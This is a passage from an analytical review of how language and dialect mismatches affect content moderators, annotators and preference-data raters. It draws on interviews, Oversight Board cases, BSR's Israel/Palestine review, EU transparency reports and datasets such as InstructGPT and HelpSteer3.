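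Platforms depend more on users' reports where classifiers miss most hateful posts, and in Ethiopia those reports are often political. Chala interviewed 20 fact-checkers and people who answer hate speech online, including some on opposing sides of the country's ethnic politics. They described rival groups that report each other's posts in large numbers, sometimes over real abuse and sometimes to silence an opponent. A moderator who doesn't know the dispute can easily mistake such a campaign for independent complaints. Machine translation may not help. One participant showed Chala an Afan Oromo post that Facebook had translated so badly that a reader could not tell who had done what to whom.

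## What moderators and annotators say in interviews and surveys

Moderators in CDT's four-language study often had to judge posts in unfamiliar languages or dialects, as did the moderators for African markets whom Iyer describes. Elswah and colleagues interviewed 69 people for the study between March 2024 and April 2025, including moderators, platform policy staff, digital-rights advocates and content creators. They also surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and held roundtables with 39 language-technology experts. They began in the Maghreb, where they ran five focus groups with 25 people. They did not use focus groups for the other languages because individual interviews gave more detail.

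| Language | Interviews | Survey respondents | Respondents who had posts removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | 14 | 111 | 41% |
| Kiswahili | 23 | 143 | 22% |
| Tamil | 17 | 147 | 58% |
| Quechua | 15 | 161 | 42% |

The survey provides little evidence of whether moderators misread posts. The low figure for Kiswahili could mean that moderators make fewer mistakes, or that they rarely look at Kiswahili posts. Local partner organisations distributed the survey, so the respondents were not a random sample. About two thirds of the Tamil users who had lost posts thought the platform wanted to silence them, but these users can't tell whether a moderator misunderstood the post. Some users never learn of a decision. For example, TikTok moderators can tag a video as "hard to find", which keeps it out of search results.

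The interviews are more informative because at least 20 interviewees had worked as moderators, six of Arabic content and 14 of Kiswahili content.

### Who gets which posts

Outsourcing firms give Arabic-speaking moderators posts from any Arab country. A Tunisian may review posts from the Gulf, and Elswah mentions Egyptians reviewing Tunisian content in a 2025 post for the Internet Society Foundation. Even neighbouring dialects differ. The word "qar'a" means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia (Elswah, 2024, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*). One moderator told Elswah that most errors came from not understanding the language, and that knowledge of dialects had not been a hiring criterion at first.

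These accounts are good evidence of how the firm assigned work, but weak evidence of how many errors resulted. Moderators know which posts they are assigned and why they decide as they do. They don't know about misreadings that nobody caught, and there may be many of those if the person checking their work speaks the same dialect as they do. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need a random sample of decisions and people from the relevant country to judge the posts again. Platforms keep nearly all of these posts and decisions private.

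The mismatch was similar for Kiswahili, because nearly all the moderators were Kenyan and only a few had family ties in Tanzania. Elswah (2024) explains in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* that "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more likely means "gay" in Kenya. A Kenyan moderator could therefore mistake a friendly Tanzanian greeting for an insult.

Visa rules can't fully explain the hiring of Kenyans, although Elswah and colleagues give them as the reason. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former Sama moderator, reports in *Content moderation* (2024) that Sama recruited moderators for its Nairobi office from Ethiopia, Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi, Somalia, Nigeria, South Africa and Namibia. Her list of the main countries doesn't include Tanzania, which borders Kenya and has more Kiswahili speakers than any other country. A Kenyan moderator gave Elswah the simpler explanation that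 managers assumed "Swahili is just Swahili".

Kenyans working on Meta's contract also had to judge every English post they received, wherever it came from, and one recalled posts from Norway, Zimbabwe and the United States. TikTok's moderators in Nairobi reviewed only East African content. Both companies drew on the same pool of workers, so Meta sent Kenyans posts from Norway by choice, not because the labour market forced it to.

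CDT found that platforms applying worldwide policies to Tamil content rely on moderators who were not hired for their knowledge of the language or region. Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation* reports that some see only a machine translation that does not name the original language, while others have to translate the post themselves. A moderator who doesn't know that a post was in Tamil has no reason to ask a Tamil speaker about it. Abusive users also make translation harder. A Tamil language advocate described people who insult others with the classical word for "dog" instead of the everyday one, or swap its letters around, so that readers understand the insult but software misses it.

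TikTok's review tool once had a "not my language" button that let moderators pass along posts they couldn't read. Arab News' *TikTok moderators struggle to assess content in Arabic and Hebrew* (2023) reported that the company had removed the button during the war in Gaza. Without it, moderators have to guess how to judge posts they know they can't read.

### How the job produces errors

The mismatch begins with hiring. Applicants in the Maghreb only had to speak moderate English and pass an interview with a psychologist and someone from human resources. Interviewers asked few or no questions about the region whose posts the applicants would review. Many applicants did not know what the job was. Some had answered customer service advertisements, and others expected to become content creators.

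Training usually lasted about two weeks and relied on Western examples, according to Elswah and colleagues, though other moderators remembered it lasting about a month in the Maghreb and three weeks at Sama. The training ended with a test on the policies and another on dialects, and the moderators said that both were easy.

Accounts of the workload vary. Sama allowed 50 seconds per item, or 576 items in eight hours, but some moderators told CDT they reviewed 700 to 1,000 a day. A TikTok moderator in the Maghreb reviewed about 170 videos a day, with between 20 seconds and a minute for each. Even at a minute each, that is less than three hours of work. Videos take longer than text and the contracts differed, but some of these numbers are probably misremembered or leave out part of the work. The moderators agree that they had to hurry. Some played videos at higher speed, and some watched only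 a fraction of a post before deciding.

Moderators also had few ways to find out what a post meant. A Kenyan moderator who worked at Sama told Gebrekidan that staff could not browse the internet or talk to colleagues while reviewing, although they had a group chat. They could not discuss posts with friends or family either. A Kenyan who was unsure about a Tanzanian phrase could ask the quality analyst, who checks moderators' decisions, but the analyst was also Kenyan. One moderator recalled that the analyst would tell them to decide now and raise the question at the next training session. The moderator still lost points if the decision was wrong.

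Those points affected pay, because Sama paid a bonus of $100 every three months to moderators whose accuracy stayed at 90% or above, on top of a basic wage of about $1.50 an hour. Accuracy here can mean agreement with the analyst, so a firm could penalise the moderator who understands the posts best. In an invented example, 30% of a moderator's posts are Tanzanian and the analyst misreads two in five of those. A moderator who judged every post correctly would score 88% and lose the bonus, while one who made the same mistakes as the analyst would score 100%.

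Moderators also leave before they have learned enough. Kenyan moderators said they picked up Tanzanian usage over time, but Elswah argues that trauma and low pay drive out people with this experience. Sometimes a whole team leaves at once. Elswah's Kenyan interviewees said that when Majorel took over Meta's moderation contract from Sama in 2023, it recruited new people instead of the moderators Sama had laid off.

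### TikTok's regional rules

TikTok tries to avoid some of these problems by adapting its rules to local norms. For Arabic content, it divided the Middle East and North Africa into three areas, each with its own list of slurs and cultural rules:

| Area | Countries | Woman in short sleeves |
|---|---|---|
| MENA 1 | Lebanon, Egypt, Palestine, Syria | Allowed |
| MENA 2 | Sudan, Yemen, the Gulf states | Not allowed |
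| MENA 3 | Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania, Libya | Allowed |

In *How to Moderate Cleavage on Social Media?* (Elswah, 2024), one moderator said he had to judge how many centimetres of cleavage a video showed. In East Africa, the rules for khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, varied by country. Moderators took no action on khat videos from Kenya, because khat is a legitimate cash crop there, but had to tag those from Tanzania as showing drugs. They also allowed videos of bare-breasted women at traditional ceremonies in Kenya, which many companies with worldwide nudity rules would remove.

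These rules are hard to apply because a moderator may cover several areas in one shift. For each video, she has to notice where it comes from and remember the right rule. TikTok later merged the first two areas, whose rules on short sleeves had differed, and moderators had to relearn the rule. The company's instructions were so vague that experienced moderators wrote their own list of interpretations for new colleagues, and they maintained a spreadsheet of slurs, organisations and flags. Such a list could contain local knowledge that the official rules lack, but it could also pass one person's mistake on to every newcomer, and the company might never find out.

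Country-specific rules don't help much if the moderators come from other countries. A Kenyan moderator can learn that khat is forbidden in Tanzanian videos, but rules can't cover every way Tanzanians use a word.

### Moderators matched by country at JamiiForums

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, matches moderators to content from their own country, so Rwandans review posts from Rwanda. A staff member told Elswah that local knowledge also helps the platform resist government demands to remove posts, because the moderators know the local dispute and can tell why officials want a post removed.

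Digital-rights advocates praised the results, but nobody has measured whether JamiiForums makes fewer mistakes than Facebook or TikTok. Its relatively small size may explain part of its reputation. The platform uses software only to remove spam and insults and to hide posts that several users have reported. A moderator then decides whether to restore a hidden post. Users in both East Africa and the Maghreb described mass reporting, which a group could use on JamiiForums to hide a post it dislikes until a moderator reviews it.

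Hiring a team of moderators for every country would be expensive for a global platform, but Facebook or TikTok could start by sending Tanzanian posts to a few Tanzanians, which would cost far less.

### How annotation work reaches the wrong people

The labels that train automatic filters come from a similar system. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 AI experts, including people at Meta, TikTok and OpenAI, who work on the same four languages. One said their company had Kenyan moderators label text in Swahili dialects that the moderators did not understand. This supports the earlier accounts from moderators, though the two projects are not fully independent because Elswah worked on both.

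Companies sometimes try to send texts to annotators who know the language, but they depend on software to identify it, so even a good annotator could receive the wrong posts. The software confuses Arabic with Farsi and Urdu because the scripts overlap. It also has trouble telling Tamil mixed with English from Kannada or Telugu mixed with English, because the three languages share many word roots. Researchers said that tools for collecting posts often mistake other languages for English when people write them in Latin letters.

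Other texts never reach an annotator because researchers, to save money, often use sentiment or toxicity software to pick out negative posts and have people label only those. A Kenyan researcher complained that Google's Perspective API applied an American scale. Americans may call a friend "dawg", but in Kenya the word is disrespectful. If the software scores such a post as friendly and drops it, annotators who know the Kenyan meaning can't correct the mistake because they never see the post.

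Nationality alone doesn't give annotators some of the knowledge they need. A Tamil researcher worked with feminist activists and survivors of harassment, who recognised "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. They also saw "you are my sweetheart" as part of the harassment that Indian women receive online. The researcher expected gig workers, who are usually men, to call that comment harmless. Giving both groups the same comments would be an easy way to test this prediction.

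Academic researchers could rarely afford such annotators for long. They often relied on undergraduates instead, and some participants in CDT's Kiswahili roundtable had turned to ChatGPT. The companies have more money but, according to the experts, spend little of it on languages from less profitable markets. One expert who had worked at a social media company recalled that it had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring.

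### Two sides of a war in one team

Gebrekidan based her report on her own time at Sama and on interviews and questionnaires with more than 15 former colleagues, all under pseudonyms. Her main subject is the damage that the work did to their mental health, but she also describes how Sama staffed its Ethiopian team during the Tigray war:

| When | Moderators hired |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 for Amharic and about 20 for Oromo, half of the latter Kenyans |
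| March 2021 | 8 for Tigrinya |
| 2022 | 12 more for Tigrinya, and one Eritrean |

For the first four months of the war, Sama had nobody assigned to review posts in Tigrinya. It later treated its Amharic and Tigrinya speakers, about 38 people, as a single "market", although many belonged to groups that were fighting each other. They met every two weeks to discuss posts they had disagreed on. Gebrekidan calls these sessions "another war zone" and says management could not resolve some of the disputes. Most of the supervisors were Kenyan, and a team in Dublin sent changes to the rules.

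Facebook also used the moderators' work to train its software. If a manager settled a dispute by picking a side, the software could have learned to treat that side's view as correct, though Gebrekidan does not say which labels went into the training data.

The account is partisan in places, understandably, because Sama had laid off its author and her colleagues, and former moderators were suing Sama and Meta. She also makes at least one mistake, dating the first Tigrinya hires to a year after the war began instead of four months. But she was in a position to know who worked in the office and what they argued about, and Sama or Meta could easily correct the number of Tigrinya speakers if it were wrong.

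Sama needed people like these moderators, who could read the posts and knew the conflict, but the work was especially hard on them. Tigrayans reviewed footage of killings in Tigray without knowing whether their families were alive, and some had only just fled the war. Gebrekidan's interviewees said that Sama often refused them leave and that its counsellors made things worse.

### Sudanese annotators who gave up on neutrality

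A project in Kenya and Sudan gave local annotators much better conditions. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*, Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026) worked with six Kenyan and five Sudanese peacebuilders, including activists, researchers and election observers. The Kenyans looked for polarising posts and the Sudanese for hate speech. Both groups helped define the categories, and at least three people labelled each post independently. They then discussed the posts they disagreed on most and revised the labels.

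The researchers interviewed all six Kenyans and four of the Sudanese before and after the work. The Sudanese had labelled posts about a war in their own country, sometimes just after an atrocity. They concluded that trauma and ideology inevitably shape an annotator's judgement, and that people so close to the events could not achieve "non-bias". Several participants saw this as a fact about human annotation that users of the resulting classifier should know, not as a fault to correct.

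They have a point, but outsiders would not necessarily have done better. Though outsiders may be less partisan, they can fail to notice an insult. In Sudan, an Arabic phrase meaning "the wonderful ones" had come to be used as ethnic hate speech. An annotator with no stake in the war would probably have labelled it harmless, as might an Arabic speaker who had not followed recent arguments online.

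A project can make partisanship easier to see. Participants said the discussions were among the most valuable parts of the work, because people had to explain their reasons and could see how their own experience had influenced them. This worked among a few volunteers who shared a commitment to peacebuilding. Sama's moderators also met to discuss disputed posts, but they included people from opposing sides, had an accuracy score to protect and could not change the rules. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most. The peacebuilders' praise is also somewhat weaker evidence because they were describing their own project to the people who ran it.

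Cheboi and colleagues then trained a classifier on each group's labels. The one trained on the Sudanese group's labels caught 39% of the hateful posts in a test set, while the better of two general Arabic classifiers caught 26%. But the Sudanese group had also labelled the test set, so any bias they shared would have been in both the training and test labels, raising their classifier's score.

In Kenya, local labels did not give the same advantage. The peacebuilders' classifier caught 10 of the 64 polarising posts in the test set, with 17 false alarms. An existing polarisation classifier caught 21, with 65 false alarms. The peacebuilders' classifier was trained on only 70 polarising posts, so its result reflects the shortage of examples more than the quality of the annotators' judgement.

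## Outside reviews of moderation decisions and staffing

An outside reviewer can examine a single decision closely and find mistakes that moderators never hear about. Meta's Oversight Board can ask the company how many people reviewed a post, what languages they spoke and which internal instructions they followed. The Board also consults translators and country experts, and publishes its reasons. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but can reject its wider recommendations.

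Four of its cases include mistakes in both directions:

| Case | Language | What reviewers decided | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knin cartoon | Croatian | About 40 decisions to leave it up | Remove |
| Post about China | Burmese | Four decisions that it broke the rules | Restore |
| "Two buttons" meme | English | Two decisions that it broke the rules, each citing a different rule | Restore |
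| Reclaimed slurs | Arabic and English | Three decisions to remove it, two to allow it | Removal was wrong |

### Forty decisions on a cartoon

In December 2021 a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper". In it, rats take over the city of Knin, a piper leads them into a tractor that disappears, and everyone else lives happily ever after. The video never mentions Serbs, but the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* explains how it refers to them. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995, and some of the Serbs who fled did so on tractors. The piper comes from Čavoglave, a village known for an anti-Serb war song.

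Users reported the video 397 times. Croatian-speaking reviewers looked at it about 40 times and left it up every time. After enough of these decisions, Meta's software began rejecting new reports automatically. The Board ruled that the video compared Serbs to vermin and celebrated their violent expulsion.

The reviewers probably understood the cartoon, since comments under the post show that ordinary viewers did. Meta had told reviewers to apply the letter of the rules without assessing intent, and the Board inferred that they took the rule to require an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta's policy staff at first read it the same way and decided that the video broke only the "spirit" of the policy. They later concluded that it broke the letter too. The reviewers therefore more likely misread the rule than acted out of ignorance or prejudice, although some may also have found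 the joke acceptable.

A shared reading of the rule explains the 40 identical decisions better than 40 separate mistakes do. The agreement is less surprising than it seems, because a removal would have ended the reviews. But if each reviewer had independently had even a one in ten chance of removing the video, only about 1.5% of such posts would have survived 40 reviews. More Croatian speakers would not have corrected a shared reading of the rule.

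### One Burmese word for a state and its people

The Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot* concerns a post from April 2021, two months after Myanmar's army seized power. The user proposed ways to cut off the army's funding and, in passing, cursed "ta-yote" for its treatment of Hong Kong. The word can mean China or the Chinese. Facebook banned profanity aimed at people because of their national origin but allowed attacks on countries.

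Four reviewers from Facebook's Burmese team assessed the post. The first labelled a shared copy as hate speech after Facebook had selected it as training material for a classifier, and Facebook's software then traced the original. Two more reviewers agreed with the label, and the fourth rejected an appeal from the user, who had asked for someone who understood the language.

The Board consulted one translator in Myanmar and another abroad, and neither had any doubt that the word referred to the state. The sentence was about financial policy, and the post used terms that Myanmar's government and the Chinese embassy use for each other. The Board also noted that half a million people had seen the post and nobody had reported it, though that is weaker evidence in a country where users had long found it difficult to report posts.

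Facebook then disclosed a policy it had never published. Because intent is hard to judge in large volumes of posts, it treated the phrase as an attack on both the people and the state unless the user made clear they meant only the state. An English speaker can avoid the problem by writing "China", but a Burmese speaker using "ta-yote" has to rely on context. The reviewers may therefore have understood the post and followed a default that works poorly for Burmese. They may also have read it too quickly, since the Board thought the surrounding text supplied the context Facebook wanted.

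Facebook had some reason to be cautious. It cited reports of growing anti-Chinese feeling after the coup and of an alleged arson attack on a Chinese-financed factory in which several Chinese people were injured, trapped or killed. But the mistake went beyond one user's post, because the label had also gone into the classifier's training data as an example of hate speech, and the Board told Facebook to correct it there.

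### Satire that divided the Board

The Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* concerns a cartoon posted by a user in the United States. A sweating character with a Turkish flag over its face must choose between two red buttons, labeled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Both the post and the review concerned English text, so language was hardly the obstacle.

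One moderator found that the meme was hate speech, and another found that it broke the rule against cruel and insensitive posts. Facebook cited the second rule when it removed the meme, then switched to the hate-speech rule on appeal without telling the user.

To see the satire, a reader needs to know that this meme usually exposes a contradiction, and that the Turkish government denies the genocide. Most of the Board thought the user was mocking Turkey for denying the killings while also justifying them. A minority thought the user might be endorsing the two statements. Facebook had similarly argued that the sweating character could be condemning or embracing them.

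The user told the Board that the comment was meant to show the irony of a historical event. This is close to a first-party label, though someone who wants a post restored has a reason to describe it favourably. Board members had expert advice and plenty of time and still disagreed, so it would be harsh to call the moderators' decision a simple misreading. The moderators' instructions included an unpublished exception for satire, but applying it required knowledge and time. The Board recommended giving moderators both, along with access to the company's local teams. It also asked Facebook to let users say in an appeal that an exception applies. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, the company committed to do this.

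### Five reviews of the reclaimed slurs

Meta's reviewers were less consistent about the Instagram post on "zamel" and other Arabic insults, described earlier. Two users had reported it for nudity and sexual solicitation. One reviewer took no action, and another removed it as hate speech. A third restored it on appeal, a fourth removed it after a new report, and a fifth rejected the second appeal. The first may have been checking only for nudity, so only one of the five may have applied the exception for reclaimed slurs.

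Meta restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to review it. The Oversight Board observed that this route mostly helps posts that Meta's staff are likely to see, which puts users who write in other languages at a disadvantage.

Meta's detailed instructions existed only in English. In the Burmese case, the Board had recommended translating them into the languages moderators review, but Meta declined because all its moderators were fluent in English. The Board repeated the advice for Arabic, arguing that instructions built around American English may not fit other languages. The Arabic case does not show that a translation would have helped, and at least one reviewer reached the right decision with the English version.

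### Unusual cases and ordinary errors

The Oversight Board prefers cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about the rules, according to its *Announcing the Board’s Next Case*. Because these cases are not a random sample, four rulings against Meta provide almost no evidence of how often its moderators are wrong.

The way cases reach the Board may also distort the mix of errors it sees. If one moderator doesn't know a word, the next may know it and correct the mistake on appeal, but a faulty instruction can survive every appeal because each reviewer follows it. Mistakes caused by rules therefore probably make up a larger share of the Board's cases than of all moderation errors, compared with simple misreadings. The Board also doesn't learn of a wrongful removal if the user gives up.

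European users can also turn to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes about six platforms, including disputes over posts that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Users decide which disputes to bring, whereas a board chooses cases that raise important questions, but the people who bring disputes are not a random sample either.

Estimating how often a platform fails requires a sample drawn before anyone complains. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, with three labels for each tweet. Only 0.29% were hateful, which shows how much the Board's cases differ from ordinary traffic.

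Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter's account suspensions explain less than half of the missing 20%, which also includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than harmless ones. This is strong evidence that Twitter left up most hate speech, but it doesn't show that moderators misread it, since they may never have seen many of these tweets.

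### Arabic and Hebrew during the fighting of May 2021

The Oversight Board also asked Meta to commission a review of whether it moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. The request followed the fighting that prompted Magdy and colleagues' study of deleted Arabic posts. Meta hired BSR, the consultancy that had assessed the company's conduct in Myanmar. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, examined individual cases and saw internal data that it did not publish.

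BSR found that Meta wrongly removed posts and missed violations in both languages, with more wrongful removals per user in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. On some days there were up to ten times the usual number of posts to review.

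Meta's rules also affected Palestinians and Israelis differently. Meta bans praise of terrorist organisations, including Hamas, which governed Gaza. A Palestinian who praised something the local authorities had done could therefore break the rule, while an Israeli who praised their own government would not.

Comparing mistakes per user does not show which reviewers were more accurate. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 Arabic-speaking users write 200 borderline posts and 1,000 Hebrew-speaking users write 50. If reviewers wrongly remove 10% of each group's posts, the Arabic speakers lose 20 and the Hebrew speakers lose five, although the reviewers are equally accurate. BSR acknowledged that it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules.

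BSR's evidence on dialect is weaker than some accounts suggest. BSR listed two possible causes of wrongful removals for Meta to investigate: that Arabic posts "may not have been routed" to people who knew the dialect, and that the software made more errors in Palestinian Arabic. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, BSR's web page, leaves out the "may" and cites insufficient routing as an example of unintentional bias. Moderators have described receiving posts from any Arab country, which makes the routing explanation plausible. But BSR did not estimate how many posts Meta removed because a reviewer didn't know the dialect.

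BSR traced one mistake to an employee in Meta's outsourced services, who copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Instagram and Facebook users had mostly been using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. If Meta had required a second person to check the list, someone with a basic knowledge of Jerusalem could have spotted the mistake, even without knowing Palestinian Arabic.

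### Sending posts to people who know the place

BSR made 21 recommendations, including better routing of Arabic posts by dialect or region. Meta (2022) replied that it was assessing whether this was feasible, though it had already launched software to detect hostile speech in Hebrew. In November 2024, Meta introduced a system that identifies an Arabic post's dialect and prioritizes sending the post to moderators likely to understand it.

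Meta (2025) marked the recommendation complete in its final update. It said it expected the system to reduce errors, but gave no error rates from before or after the launch. It also did not publish the figures behind an internal assessment, which had concluded that routing would make decisions on the most serious content more precise. The benefit depends on whether software can recognise dialects in writing, which many of the native speakers in Abu Farha and Magdy's study could not do. Meta could measure the effect by sending a random half of Palestinian posts through the new system and the other half through the old one, then asking Palestinians who don't know which system handled each post to check the decisions.

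Google uses this kind of matching to evaluate search results. Under its published guidelines for search raters, each task has a locale, meaning a language and a country. Raters must know the locale well enough to represent the people who live there, and should tell their employer if they don't. They must judge by local cultural standards instead of their personal opinions. For the query "football", a British rater should expect results about a different sport than an American rater would, although both read English.

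Rating search results is easier to organise than moderation. Google can choose its sample of searches in advance and use the ratings to evaluate its ranking systems, so a rater's absence does not leave a threat online. A moderation team has to handle whatever arrives, including a tenfold surge during a war. Some raters may not meet the requirements in the guidelines, because European rater accounts are bought and sold.

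Formally, Meta has long had a similar system. In the Arabic case, it told the Oversight Board that it assigned reviewers to "markets" according to their language skills and cultural knowledge. Each market is a combination of countries and languages or dialects. Meta had sent the post about slurs to both its general Arabic and its Maghreb markets. The reviewers in the Croatian and Burmese cases also spoke the right language. Matching alone would probably not have prevented those mistakes, though it might well prevent the ones BSR suspected in Palestinian Arabic.

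### How many moderators each language has

Outsiders used to know little about how many people platforms employed for each language. According to the European Commission, the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation at least twice a year, including their moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise. The law requires staffing numbers only for official EU languages, so a company can comply without disclosing how many people review content in Burmese or Amharic.

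Euronews (2024) reported that in the first half of 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none specifically for Maltese or Irish. Eight people covered Croatian and also reviewed Serbian posts. They could presumably read both languages, but the Knin cartoon shows that judging a dispute between Serbs and Croats can require much more than knowing the language.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the reported numbers of moderators with estimates of how much people post in each language on six platforms. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English, and smaller platforms had no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users. The gap may be partly an artefact, because most Spanish and Portuguese posts come from outside Europe and a report on European moderation may leave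 out some of the people who review them.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated what such differences could mean for users. In their simulation, software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting, and moderators worked down the list. With the moderator numbers Twitter had reported, this prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate on average across six languages. English, French and German users saw meaningfully less of it, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many because there were more posts and the software performed worse.

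In the tweets themselves, however, Tonneau and colleagues found no relationship between a hateful tweet's language and its chance of removal. Their sample contained too few hateful tweets to detect anything but a large difference, so they could have missed a modest benefit from the bigger teams. Or Twitter may have used its English-speaking moderators mainly for other things, such as scams, which it removed much more often.

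Money may not be the obstacle. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and about $21 million a year for German. Both are far below the largest fines that British and German law allowed.

### Software in place of moderators

TikTok appears to be moving away from human review. It reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, which is 41% fewer than the 6,354 in its October 2024 report but 64 more than in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, software made 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals without human review.

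Software's 94% share of removals does not measure how much of the moderators' work it does. The other 5.9% comes to about six million removals, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. If moderators in the EU work at anything like the pace of the Maghreb moderator who recalled 170 videos a day, they must spend most of their time on videos that stay up, on appeals or on other tasks. "Automated" removal can also mean recognising a copy of a video that a person has already banned, which requires no new judgement.

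Like Facebook's figures for Myanmar, the percentage leaves out harmful posts that nobody removed. It also doesn't separate mistakes in Estonian from mistakes in English, and a platform could raise it by deleting more harmless videos.

Comparisons between companies are not yet reliable. The first transparency reports in a common EU format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports of eight large platforms against 630 million records of individual moderation actions that the companies had sent to a public EU database. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, and some gave information in their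 reports that contradicted their database records. The database doesn't include the text of the posts, so a Croatian or Arabic speaker couldn't use it to check whether a decision was right, even if the records were perfect.

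## Who supplies preference data and what has been measured in it

An often repeated description of the people who compare chatbot answers comes from a survey in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, and 19 of them answered the survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had 5% each, or one person. Lodoen and Orchard give the combined Filipino and Bangladeshi share as half, but it was 44% in the survey, or about eight people. In the survey for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% of the 21 raters who answered were American and 30% Filipino.

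OpenAI did little to match the InstructGPT raters to particular cultures. It thought that 99% or more of the data might be in English, with the rest in at least 20 other languages. It asked applicants which "topics or cultural groups" they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, which relied on them knowing the limits of their own knowledge. It also scored applicants on how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a soft cut-off at 75%. An applicant who spotted an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it. The instructions for judging the finished model did ask raters to be "sensitive to internationality", for example by not assuming that "football" means American football.

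### Where NVIDIA's annotators were

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general questions, science and coding, and a company called Translated supplied those for 13 languages other than English.

| Location of annotators | General | Science | Coding | Other languages |
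|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3% | 58.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| Britain | 16.9% | 17.0% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.5% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Egypt | under 0.05% | none | 15.4% | none |
| China | none | none | none | 12.9% |
| South Korea | under 0.05% | none | under 0.05% | 7.1% |
| Kenya | none | none | none | 0.6% |
| Nigeria | none | none | none | 0.6% |

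(The original lists Britain under two codes in the last column, at 2.1% each, which the table adds together.)

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland supplied 89% of the annotators who judged general questions, which came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If someone in Lagos had written one of these questions in English, an American would most likely have judged the answers. Preference data's reputation as the work of poor countries partly fits for coding, where India and Egypt supplied over a third of the annotators.

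For the other languages, Wang and colleagues required annotators to be fluent, which does not guarantee that they knew the user's country. Chinese made up 30% of this part of the dataset, and the researchers did not separate simplified from traditional characters when they chose prompts. An annotator in Taiwan may therefore have judged answers meant for a reader in Beijing. None of the 13 languages is native to Africa, so the annotators in Kenya and Nigeria did not judge answers in Kiswahili or Hausa.

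Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgements, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Agreement in the finished data is therefore very high, with weighted kappas between 0.86 and 0.90. This procedure removes careless answers, but if only one of five annotators recognised a local insult, it would remove that judgement too. The team had already filtered out prompts and answers with profanity, stereotypes or harmful content, so a reward model can learn very little from the data about slurs in any language.

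Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently or that the non-English prompts were easier. Someone comparing the English and Chinese ratings without knowing about the two vendors could easily mistake this for a cultural difference.

It is harder to find out who rates answers for the leading commercial assistants. Juzek and Ward (2025) wrote in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* that all major technology companies obscure the details of how they collect human feedback. Wang and colleagues noted the same year that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, but job advertisements don't show the make-up of a workforce. Datasets that outsiders can analyse don't reliably include even an anonymous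 number for each rater, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026).

### What native raters know

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) matched raters to both the subject and the language of the questions. Their dataset has 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Many came from existing collections, and international students wrote another 646 based on social media posts about what had surprised people abroad. Nine language models answered each question, and native speakers ranked the answers by how culturally appropriate they were and scored them from 1 to 10.

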